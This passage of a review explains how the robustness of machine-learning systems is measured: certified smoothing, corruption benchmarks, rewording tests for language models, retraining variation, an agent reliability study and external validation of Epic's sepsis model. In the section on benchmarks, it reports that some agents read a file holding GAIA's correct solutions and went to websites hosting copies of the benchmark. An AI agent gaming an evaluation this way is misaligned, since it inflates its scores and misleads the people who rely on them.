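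Smoothing has also become faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through the network. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Its comparison of earlier methods on CIFAR-10 shows that guarantees weaken as the range grows. The best of those methods certified 69.8% of images at radius 0.5 and 29.2% at radius 3, where the radius is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. When the base network was trained without noise, the same method certified only about 10%, about what guessing would achieve with ten categories.

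People other than the developer can also check such proofs. Teams that write verification software enter it in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, and that they had to finalise their settings before the final test sets became public. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the 2026 contest in Lisbon ran every tool themselves on standard hardware. Both contests used one file format for the networks and another for the properties to prove. With files in these formats, a regulator or a court's expert could in principle rerun a developer's proof using somebody else's software.

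### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks of a proof

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers the use of such proofs under the name "formal methods". The developer describes the system as a mathematical model, states a requirement mathematically, and then applies a method that gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Inconclusive results are common because the faster methods are conservative and may fail to certify a network that is stable. A forum told only that "no counterexample was found" should ask whether there was a proof.

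The standard requires clearly defined attributes for the domain. For a system that finds faces, these might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and at least 70% of the face in view. A stability criterion must include at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected stability, which comes close to Freiesleben and Grote's four parts. Two networks are comparable only if they perform the same task and the proofs cover the same domain and objective. By this rule, the 29.2% on CIFAR-10 is not comparable with the 12% that Cohen and colleagues reached on ImageNet, even though both are for a "radius of 3", because the images and the way of measuring distance differ.

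ISO/IEC also distinguish local from global guarantees. A global guarantee covers every possible input and is easier to define when each input has a clear meaning, as in a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Most proofs are local. They cover the neighbourhood of one test image and do not extend to other images. Cohen and colleagues' 37% is therefore partly an estimate from a sample of 500 ImageNet photos, and a share estimated from that many is typically off by about two percentage points. Like any test score, it also applies only to photos of the same kind.

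The greater weakness is that the neighbourhood leaves out ordinary changes. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Raising all of them by one step out of 255 is a change of size 1.52. A certificate of radius 1 does not cover even the slightest uniform brightening that an ordinary image file can record, and one of radius 3 covers a single step but not two. The classifier may well handle a brighter photo correctly, but the certificate does not show that it will. A new X-ray machine changes every pixel, usually by much more.

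Certificates of this kind make more sense against an attacker who wants to alter an image unnoticed, but attackers don't have to limit themselves to small changes to pixel values. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that a certificate does not yet show that a model is secure.

### Corruption benchmarks

A stress test can include changes that are too large or too complicated for a proof. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced one called ImageNet-C, which uses programs to damage ordinary ImageNet photos in 15 ways, such as motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Testers run a classifier on all 75 versions of each photo and count its errors.

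The result is an average, whereas a certificate covers the worst case. Suppose a classifier makes 5% errors under 14 of the corruptions and 80% in fog. Its average error is only 10%, but it would be unsafe for driving in fog. The average also weights all 15 corruptions equally, although snow is a regular problem for a car in Norway and irrelevant to a microscope.

Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed two measures that lead to different conclusions about whether image classifiers had become more robust. The first compares a classifier's errors on damaged photos with those of AlexNet, an older network whose score is 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made roughly a quarter fewer errors. The second counts only the additional errors that the damage causes, and on it ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet.

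Both scores can be right because ResNet-50 started with a much lower error rate on clean photos, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. For a single corruption with exactly these two scores, AlexNet's error rate would rise to about 77%, while ResNet-50's would rise by slightly more but reach only about 59%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from the second measure that robustness in itself had barely changed, but a customer would probably care more about the first. Some other designs improved on both measures, such as ResNeXt-50, which scored 68.2 and 88.6.

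Developers can also train a system on a published list of changes. In earlier experiments, a network trained on one type of blur did not learn to cope with others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, since the results would overstate robustness, and supplied four others for use during development. They hoped a fixed list would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

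*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a later criticism that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it tests each damaged photo as if the system had seen no similar damage before. A camera on a foggy road may record the same fog for an hour, and a system could use that time to adapt.

### Artificial and natural changes

Developers test classifiers on artificially damaged images because the damage is easy to produce and can be specified exactly. They hope that a classifier that withstands this damage will also withstand changes nobody designed. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this hope on 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions used artificially changed photos, and others used unaltered photos from new sources, including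 ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating the original test set's collection process. Classifiers do worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, although people label both about equally well.

A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that better classifiers do better everywhere. Taori and colleagues took 78 classifiers with no special robustness training and plotted their accuracy on the new photos against their accuracy on the old ones. For ImageNetV2 the points lay almost perfectly on a line once they had rescaled the axes. This gives an expected accuracy β for every level of ordinary accuracy, and *effective robustness* is what a classifier f achieves beyond it:

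ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the new one. A classifier on the line has a ρ of zero, and any gain it makes on the new photos comes from being a better classifier in general.

Many classifiers with special training did better than expected on artificial changes, but this was a poor predictor of their robustness to natural ones. The correlation between average accuracy on damaged photos and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For small worst-case changes, the kind that certificates cover, it was −0.05. None of the artificial tests reliably predicted results on natural changes. Blur and brightness were among the better predictors for new collections of photos, yet training on them did little to improve robustness on those collections.

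More varied training data was the only remedy that helped with several natural changes, and it did not help much. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a model trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy instead of 8.6. Another network trained on the same images had a ρ slightly below zero.

Effective robustness can make a system look better than it is. Taori and colleagues took short runs of nearly identical video frames and scored each classifier on the frame where it did worst. On one set of videos, classifiers trained to resist small worst-case changes scored an average of 6.7 percentage points higher than expected for their general level of accuracy. But the training also lowered their general accuracy, and on the worst frames they were 8.5 points less accurate than the same type of network without it.

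Exceptions to the overall finding soon appeared. Another team released ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, together with a training method based on artificially distorted images. Taori and colleagues found that this method, combined with a similar one, scored 11.2 points above expectations on ImageNet-R. One classifier trained against worst-case changes scored 22.7 points above expectations, and this time it also did better in absolute terms. Perhaps such training makes classifiers rely less on fine texture, which a painting lacks but a new photo keeps. Whether artificial robustness carries over seems to depend on the natural change involved, so a developer who relies on it needs evidence for the particular change the system will face.

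### Rewording a question

Language models ordinarily face changes in how users word the same question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known tests, then gave all the versions to 34 models. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test.

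Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. These counts don't show how large the drops were, and even a small drop would count as doing worse. Lunardi and colleagues compared each original score with the spread of scores from 1,000 random mixtures of wordings, which should be very narrow with so many questions. The models' ranking hardly changed. Taori and colleagues saw a similar pattern with new photos, where the better classifiers stayed ahead although all of them lost accuracy. A standard test may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models but not for promising that one of them will be right 80% of the time.

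Consistency alone can again mislead. Four of the models each got the same score on all six tests, with scores ranging from 22% to 27%. With four options per question, we would expect such scores if each model always picked the same option. Such a model is perfectly robust to rewording, but only because its answer doesn't depend on the question.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *The Wording Effect*. They drew 500 problems from each of three tests, had a language model reword them and discarded the rewordings that a checking model flagged as changing the answer, which left about 20 per problem. Eight models then answered every version, with random variation in their output switched off. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 38.2% of the problems in every one of their wordings and 99.2% in at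 least one.

Phi-4's 38.2% counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right, so it doesn't show that the model fails on most rewordings. The figure can fall but not rise as testers add versions. If each of 20 rewordings independently spoiled 5% of the right answers, only 36% would survive all 20. The best-case figure, which requires only one right answer per problem, can rise but not fall as versions are added. On a test with four options, a program that guessed at random for each of 20 wordings would be right at least once on 99.7% of questions. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how often the model is right when a user asks a question once, in one wording.

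Some of the failures may also be the testers' fault. The most harmful rewording, which turned a problem into a series of smaller questions, led to the loss of 48.9% of right answers across all models. In one example from Thakur and colleagues, about the combined thickness of four books, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The reworded problem, which they print in shortened form, gives none of the thicknesses. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4 was right. Language models wrote the rewordings and marked the answers, and no person checked either. When the team kept the same rewriting model but changed the models that checked and marked, the average share of problems lost fell from 45.9% to 36.2%, though the ranking of models by fragility hardly changed.

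Other results are less vulnerable to these problems. Adding white space, which surely doesn't change the meaning, still made 11.7% of right answers wrong. High confidence didn't mean an answer was safe either, since 18.5% of the answers to which models had assigned the highest probability did not hold up under rewording. Testing a single rewording exposed only 30% of the unstable problems, while testing ten exposed 93%.

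Lunardi and colleagues found that among larger models, the more accurate were also more consistent, while Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. This apparent disagreement seems to come largely from the choice of measure. On the school mathematics problems, the strongest model, GPT-OSS-20B, lost 56.8 percentage points between its original and worst-case scores, while the much weaker Mistral-7B lost 45.6. But Mistral-7B originally scored only 48.4%. The stronger model is more robust when the loss is measured as a share of the answers each model originally got right, which was 60% for GPT-OSS-20B and 94% for Mistral-7B.

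These models are all much weaker than the strongest available in late 2026, so the percentages probably don't apply to those. The problem may persist, though. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models depend less on carefully chosen examples in the prompt but can still react to changes in phrasing, requested output format or available tools.

### Who chooses the range and the measure

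A developer who chooses both the range of changes and the measure can greatly affect how robust a system looks without saying anything false. The same smoothed classifier can have a certified accuracy of 49% or close to zero, depending on the radius. ResNet-50 does better than AlexNet when all errors are counted, but worse when only the additional errors caused by the changes are counted. A proof may make these choices harder to notice.

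A forum can hold a developer to a certificate because, if anyone finds a change inside the certified range that alters the label, the proof, its assumptions or the installed software must be at fault (or, with smoothing, the one-in-a-thousand chance of error came up). The forum still has to ask what the range means in practice. A certified radius of 1 tells a radiologist little about whether the system will work with a new scanner unless the developer can translate that radius into changes in scanners, lighting or compression.

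A forum can ask for a stress test's result on each change as well as the average, and ask why particular changes were included or left out. It can also keep some changes secret until the developer has finished the system, which protects against training for the test better than asking the developer not to do so. The verification contest of 2025 did something similar with its final test sets.

The choice of measure also needs a justification. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring robustness by accuracy lacks a theoretical foundation. They propose a measure that can be computed without knowing the right answers and that, in their experiments, separates models more clearly than accuracy does. It could be useful where right answers arrive late, as in cancer screening, but it can't serve as a floor because it doesn't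 show how many patients got a wrong result. Even a measure that uses the right answers can miss a failure. In the London mammography trial, the AUC missed the problem, and only the limit on the flag rate revealed it.

People outside the developer's company are often best placed to identify further changes to test. No standard list of image changes such as blur and fog includes the purchase of a particular X-ray machine, but the clinics that bought one knew about it before they used it to X-ray the first woman.

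## Repeated runs of retrained models and AI agents

A system's behaviour can vary even when nothing around it has changed. Testers find this variation by training a model again, or by giving a finished system the same task again, and comparing the results. The closer the results, the more consistent the training or the system is.

### Retraining with a new random seed

A neural network starts training with random weights and processes the training examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, and developers seldom have a reason to prefer one seed to another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) examined what happens when developers change only the seed.

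The study's name for the problem is *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training domain. With chest X-rays that carry clinicians' notes, one training run might produce a model that relies mostly on the shadow on the lung, and the next a model that relies mostly on the notes. If both score 90% on the hospital's test set, the developers can't tell from the scores that only the first will work in a hospital where nobody writes on the images.

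The team trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, with a different random seed each time. The resulting models performed almost equally well on the ordinary test photos. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary by D'Amour and Heller (2021), reports that some results on the artificially damaged photos of ImageNet-C varied between models by orders of magnitude more than the ordinary scores did. A model that did well on one kind of damage did not necessarily do well on another. More training data did not remove the effect. The pattern was similar when the team took a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images and changed only the seed of the final training stage.

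Medical models showed the same thing with changes that matter to patients. One set of models looked for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. The team tested them on a type of camera that had not supplied any training images, and their results differed more than the ordinary test scores would have led anyone to expect. Another set recognised skin conditions. Overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but accuracy for particular skin types was not. (Trained laypeople had estimated the skin types from photographs, so some of these labels may be wrong.)

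D'Amour and Heller report similar results in three other areas. Language models built on BERT varied in how much they relied on links between gender and occupation. Models that predicted sudden kidney injury from health records varied in how much they relied on signs of the patient's condition and on signs of the hospital's routines. Models that estimated disease risk from genes varied in how well they worked for other populations. They found large differences in every area where they tried the experiment.

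Only the seed had changed, so it must have caused the differences. The experiment probably understates the problem, because developers also make other choices without much thought, such as which hardware to use. It also doesn't show which of the 50 models to install. To decide that, developers need a stress test that matches the intended use, and D'Amour and Heller recommend specifying one for every model that will be used in practice.

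The result of such a test applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a company retrains its retina model every month with the same code and data, the ordinary test score will probably stay about the same while performance on the new camera changes, so someone has to repeat the camera test every month. The company could also train 50 models and keep the one that does best on the new camera. This is sensible, but that model's score will be partly due to luck, and the company needs fresh images from the camera to measure its performance accurately.

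### Decisions that another training run would reverse

Two models with the same accuracy can make errors on different people. If each makes 1,000 errors in yes-or-no decisions about the same 10,000 people, and the errors do not overlap, the models disagree on 2,000 people. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured how often retrained models agree on the decision for each person.

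They changed the training data instead of the seed. From one set of training examples, a program draws at random, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size. Some examples appear twice in the new set and others not at all. The team repeated this 101 times, trained a model on each set, and had all 101 models judge the same people. The *self-consistency* of a decision is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, agree on it. If B₀ of the B models say no and B₁ say yes, the estimate is

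SC = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

When all 101 models agree, SC is 1. When they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, the lowest possible value. A split of 82 to 19 gives 0.69.

One of the datasets was COMPAS, which contains records of defendants and whether they reoffended. ProPublica had compiled it to investigate Northpointe's software, but Cooper and colleagues trained their own models on it. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models predicted differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, self-consistency was about 0.5.

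Suppose a court relies on one of these models, and a person in that last quarter asks why it rated them likely to reoffend. The developer can answer that the model was accurate on the test data. But about half of the other models would have given the opposite rating, and the same answer would support any of them that was equally accurate. The answer therefore gives no reason for this rating over its opposite. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a learning process whose models split like this isn't confident enough to justify either outcome. Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), connects such cases with due process and the legal notion of arbitrary decisions.

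Every threshold leaves some people close to it, and human judges are inconsistent too, but the defendant usually can't tell from a rating of "high risk" whether the case was close. Because the court uses a single model, people with identical records get the same rating, but the choice of that model was still partly a matter of chance.

A decision can have high self-consistency and still be wrong, because the measure does not use the correct answer and all 101 models can make the same mistake. Self-consistency is most useful as a warning about individual cases, which a test score cannot give.

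Cooper and colleagues also tried to reduce the arbitrariness. Letting the 101 models vote helps in general, but not when the vote is 51 to 50, so their program gives no decision if self-consistency is below a chosen level. At a level of 0.75, at least 87 of the 101 models have to agree. On an old set of census records, single random forests were wrong about 17% of the time, while the voting program was wrong in 8% of the cases it decided. The models mostly disagreed on cases they often got wrong anyway, as single models were wrong in close to 40% of the cases left undecided.

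Someone else has to decide the cases the program declines, which on COMPAS would have been almost half of all cases. A variant that first averages out some of the disagreement declines fewer cases but makes more errors (14% on the census records). A human who takes over the hard cases may be no more consistent than the models were.

Training several million small models for these experiments took about 10 hours of computing. A court or regulator could therefore reasonably ask the maker of a small risk-scoring model how many retrained versions would reverse a given decision. Retraining a large language model 101 times would be far too expensive.

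A fairness test of a single model can also reflect chance variation in training. When Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, the gaps in error rates between groups became small on nearly all the standard datasets, even without any method to reduce them.

### Running an AI agent again

Each of Cooper and colleagues' models always gave the same answer for the same record, but an AI agent may give different answers to the same input. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a customer database and takes many steps to finish a task. Even with deliberate randomness switched off, small rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is can change a word in the agent's output, which can lead to a different action.

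Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a broader Princeton University study. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control assess reliability, and found four recurring concerns: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with changed conditions (robustness), fails where expected (predictability), and does limited harm when it fails (safety). They turned these into twelve scores between 0 and 1.

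| Dimension | Metric | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps one would have to edit to turn one run into another |
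| Consistency | Resources | Falls from 1 as cost, time and similar quantities vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions have a different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
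| Predictability | Discrimination | Probability that a random success had a higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation |

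Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, whose questions require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly. The second was τ-bench, in which the agent plays an airline's customer service worker, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

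The team ran every agent on every task five times, turning off random word choice where the provider allowed it. They then repeated the tasks with five rewordings each, including ones with typos and abbreviations, with tool failures injected at a rate of 20%, and with changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The team used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the records for rule violations and rate their severity.

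### Two agents with the same success rate

Agents with the same success rate can have different outcome scores. Suppose agents A and B each succeed in half of all runs. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so p is either 1 or 0 for each task, (2p − 1)² is always 1, and its outcome score is 1. Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task, so p is always 0.5, (2p − 1)² is always 0, and its outcome score is 0.

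A company could use agent A for the tasks it can do and give the others to staff, but it could not divide the work this way with agent B. However, the score does not measure how well an agent performs, so an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1.

Repeated runs can also be used to measure how often an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. This measure, which Rabanser and colleagues trace to τ-bench, is called pass^k. It is the average of pᵏ over tasks, where p is the agent's chance of succeeding in one attempt at a given task. If an agent has a 90% chance of handling a refund correctly and eight customers ask for the same refund, the chance that it handles all eight correctly is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

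This is the worst case for an average success rate of 90%. An agent that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the other 10% has the same average, but it succeeds in all eight runs on 90% of the tasks. For the two agents above, the figures are 50% for agent A and 0.4% for agent B. B looks much better than A on pass@k, the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. With eight attempts, B scores 99.6% and A scores 50%. Pass@k is the right measure for someone who can check the results and keep the best, such as a programmer with a good set of tests, but not for a customer who gets only one answer.

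With only five runs per task, an agent whose results are as random as coin tosses will sometimes get the same result four or five times by chance, so its average outcome score will be 0.2 instead of 0. More generally, an agent whose true score is C will score C + (1 − C)/5 on average, so an observed 0.70 suggests a true score of about 0.62. The team chose to describe the observed runs and did not correct for this.

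According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome. A task that an agent solved four times out of five now scores 0.36 instead of 0. Four readers alerted the team to the mistake. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan had reported outcome scores between 0.30 and 0.75. The corrected scores on the tracker, which also include newer models, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

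### Results by dimension

Outcome consistency was modest for all 15 models, and the newest were not reliably better. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied considerably, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Some of the difference may come from the formula, which gives a high score to an agent that nearly always fails. On the tracker, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency score of 0.80, while one with 50.3% accuracy has 0.55.

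Most agents coped well with technical faults. Eight of the 15 lost practically no accuracy when tools failed (a fault score of 1.00 on the tracker). Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the stronger models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense, but several lost a lot on GAIA. There, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and never recover.

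Predictability improved in that newer models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, particularly for Anthropic's Claude models, although all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely failures from likely successes, has risen somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or fallen on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80.0% of the time and has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance. If a company's staff checked only the cases where this agent was least confident, they would catch hardly more failures than if they checked the same number of cases at random.

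The newest models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench the most common violation was a wrong amount in a charge or refund. Serious violations were rare, but nine of the 15 agents on the tracker have a harm score below 0.5, which means their average violation was more severe than "medium". Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

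### How much reliability lagged behind accuracy

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but the reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which the team added for the final version, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

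The newest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026. The tracker has no results for newer models, so the study cannot show whether the lag persists in the strongest agents of late 2026.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how the two are compared. The agent at the bottom of the tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the agent at the top has 74.6% and 0.87. On a 100-point scale, accuracy is 58 points higher and reliability only 18. But reliability starts higher, so it has much less room to rise. The top agent closes 70% of the gap between the bottom agent's score and a perfect score in accuracy, and 58% in reliability, so the lag is smaller by this measure.

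Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge in their post that this need not mean slow progress. If the trend continued linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The team doesn't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Objections to the metrics

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement unless a model is almost always right, and therefore almost always consistent. The formula for outcome consistency supports this. An agent with an average success rate of a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy that minimum is 0.96, which leaves little to measure. At 80%, the highest accuracy on the tracker, the score could be anything from 0.36 to 1.

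They would count reliability as a non-issue for high-stakes autonomous work only at accuracies between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. For 99.999%, the tester needs about 300,000. Five successes in a row are weak evidence, because an agent with a 90% success rate achieves that 59% of the time.

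The robustness scores can make weak agents look better than they are. Suppose that rewording the instructions lowers one agent's accuracy from 90% to 80% and another's from 20% to 18%. Their scores are 0.89 and 0.90, so the second seems slightly more robust, even though it still fails about four times as often and the first agent's failure rate has doubled. On the tracker, the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an overall robustness of 0.92, while three agents with accuracies between 44% and 53% have 0.84 or 0.85. A weak agent may solve only tasks so easy that it still solves them when they are reworded. Testers could allow for this by comparing two agents only on tasks that both normally solve.

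Subtracting the two accuracies would be worse than dividing them, because an agent with 16.7% accuracy can lose at most 16.7 points. Rabanser and colleagues divide by ordinary accuracy to separate reliability from capability, and hold that a limited system can be very reliable at what it does. They accept that this is one of several possible ways to separate the two, and they want reliability reported next to accuracy, not in place of it. A buyer might be misled by the 0.92 alone, but is unlikely to be if the 16.7% appears beside it.

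In a public review of the preprint on PREreview, the reviewer questioned the equal weights, because in financial services broken rules matter far more than uneven computing costs. The reviewer wanted guidance on choosing weights for a particular use. Different weights can change the ranking. The top agent on the tracker scores slightly below the runner-up on consistency and robustness, and comes first only because of its predictability. Rabanser and colleagues call equal weights a default and tell users to look at the individual scores that matter for their application. They also chose the metrics before running the experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

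The reviewer also asks whether some metrics measure the same thing twice. The overall score avoids one overlap by including the Brier score but not its two components, calibration and discrimination. But the Brier score still depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.91, even though neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore be a gain in accuracy, which if anything strengthens the finding that reliability lags.

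Asking an agent to state its confidence also has weaknesses, because the answer can depend on how one asks. Rabanser and colleagues do so because better methods need access to the inside of the model, labelled training data or a second model to judge the first, which most customers of a commercial model can't get or don't want to pay for. They list the safety scores' dependence on GPT-4o's judgement as one of the study's limitations.

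It may be harmless for an AI agent to reach a correct answer in different ways. A research assistant can open two websites in either order, and a brainstorming tool is useful only if its ideas vary. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say that users can leave out the two scores for the choice and order of actions, which together make up only a ninth of the total. In other work, the steps matter even if the outcome is right. An airline agent that opens a customer's account before checking the customer's identity has broken a rule, and an auditor will find this harder to notice if every run looks different.

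### Benchmarks and workplaces

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for judging agents that people use for many kinds of work. The team also ran each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software, and other software could have changed the results. They switched off random word choice, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would in settings that maximise accuracy.

Mistakes in a benchmark can look like faults in an agent. If an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says so appears overconfident. After the team dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability and safety improved for nearly all agents, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. On GAIA, the team found that a file in a directory open to the agent contained the correct solution, and that some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team removed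 the solutions from the files and blocked the common websites before producing the final results.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that they could not measure this directly for agents because people have not agreed on what counts as a failure. An agent may, for example, reach the right result by breaking a rule. Nobody knows in advance which requests and websites an agent will meet, and its tools and data keep changing. They therefore present the twelve scores as a provisional measure. The scores do not specify the domain of a robustness claim, so a company that wants to make such a claim has to supply it.

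A company can test an agent through repeated runs when the agent's job is narrow. An airline, for example, knows its refund rules and has records of what customers ask. It could run its agent many times on those requests and require a minimum level of consistency and safety before the agent handles refunds alone. Rabanser and colleagues recommend such thresholds, and would set them lower where a person approves each action first. They also recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals, because the database may change after the agent passes.

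## Validation at other sites, at later dates and across groups

A hospital that buys a finished prediction model usually starts with the seller's test results, which come from other hospitals' patients. Finding out whether those results hold in a new place requires an *external validation*, a test of the finished model on data from places or times not used in its development.

A held-out test set can't replace external validation, because it is a random sample of the same records that supplied the training examples. The patients in both sets went through the same scanners and laboratories, the same staff filled in their records, and both sets use the same definition of the right answer. In an external validation, all of this can change at once. That makes the test more realistic, but if performance drops, the test alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

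Researchers can test a model on later patients at the same hospital, on patients elsewhere, or on live data while the model runs without affecting care, as in the London mammography trial. Models often perform worse in these tests than in the developer's own. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly identified as healthy) in external tests, although most still detected more than 85% of the sick patients.

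### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs start to fail, and quick treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplied electronic health records to 56% of US hospitals and health systems in 2021, released a model in 2018 to warn hospital staff of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals turned it on. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

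The model adds up weighted items from a patient's record, including antibiotics doctors have ordered, and gives a score between 0 and 100 several times an hour. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, set it to raise an alert at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

Epic's information sheet gave its sepsis model an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

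Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only about 12% of these patients had sepsis. Staff had to examine about eight of them to find one case. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15, which does not fit these counts.) If staff had examined patients again at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case.

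Doctors were already treating many of these patients. Of the sepsis patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% received them in time, leaving about 680 whom neither the model nor the doctors caught early enough. So the model flagged about one in five of the roughly 870 patients who could have benefited from a warning, or one such patient for every 38 alerts.

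Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. That is true, but at a higher threshold the system would have missed even more than 67% of the cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. The Michigan results don't contradict this, because the team had not tested whether the alerts saved lives.

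### The same model with another definition of success

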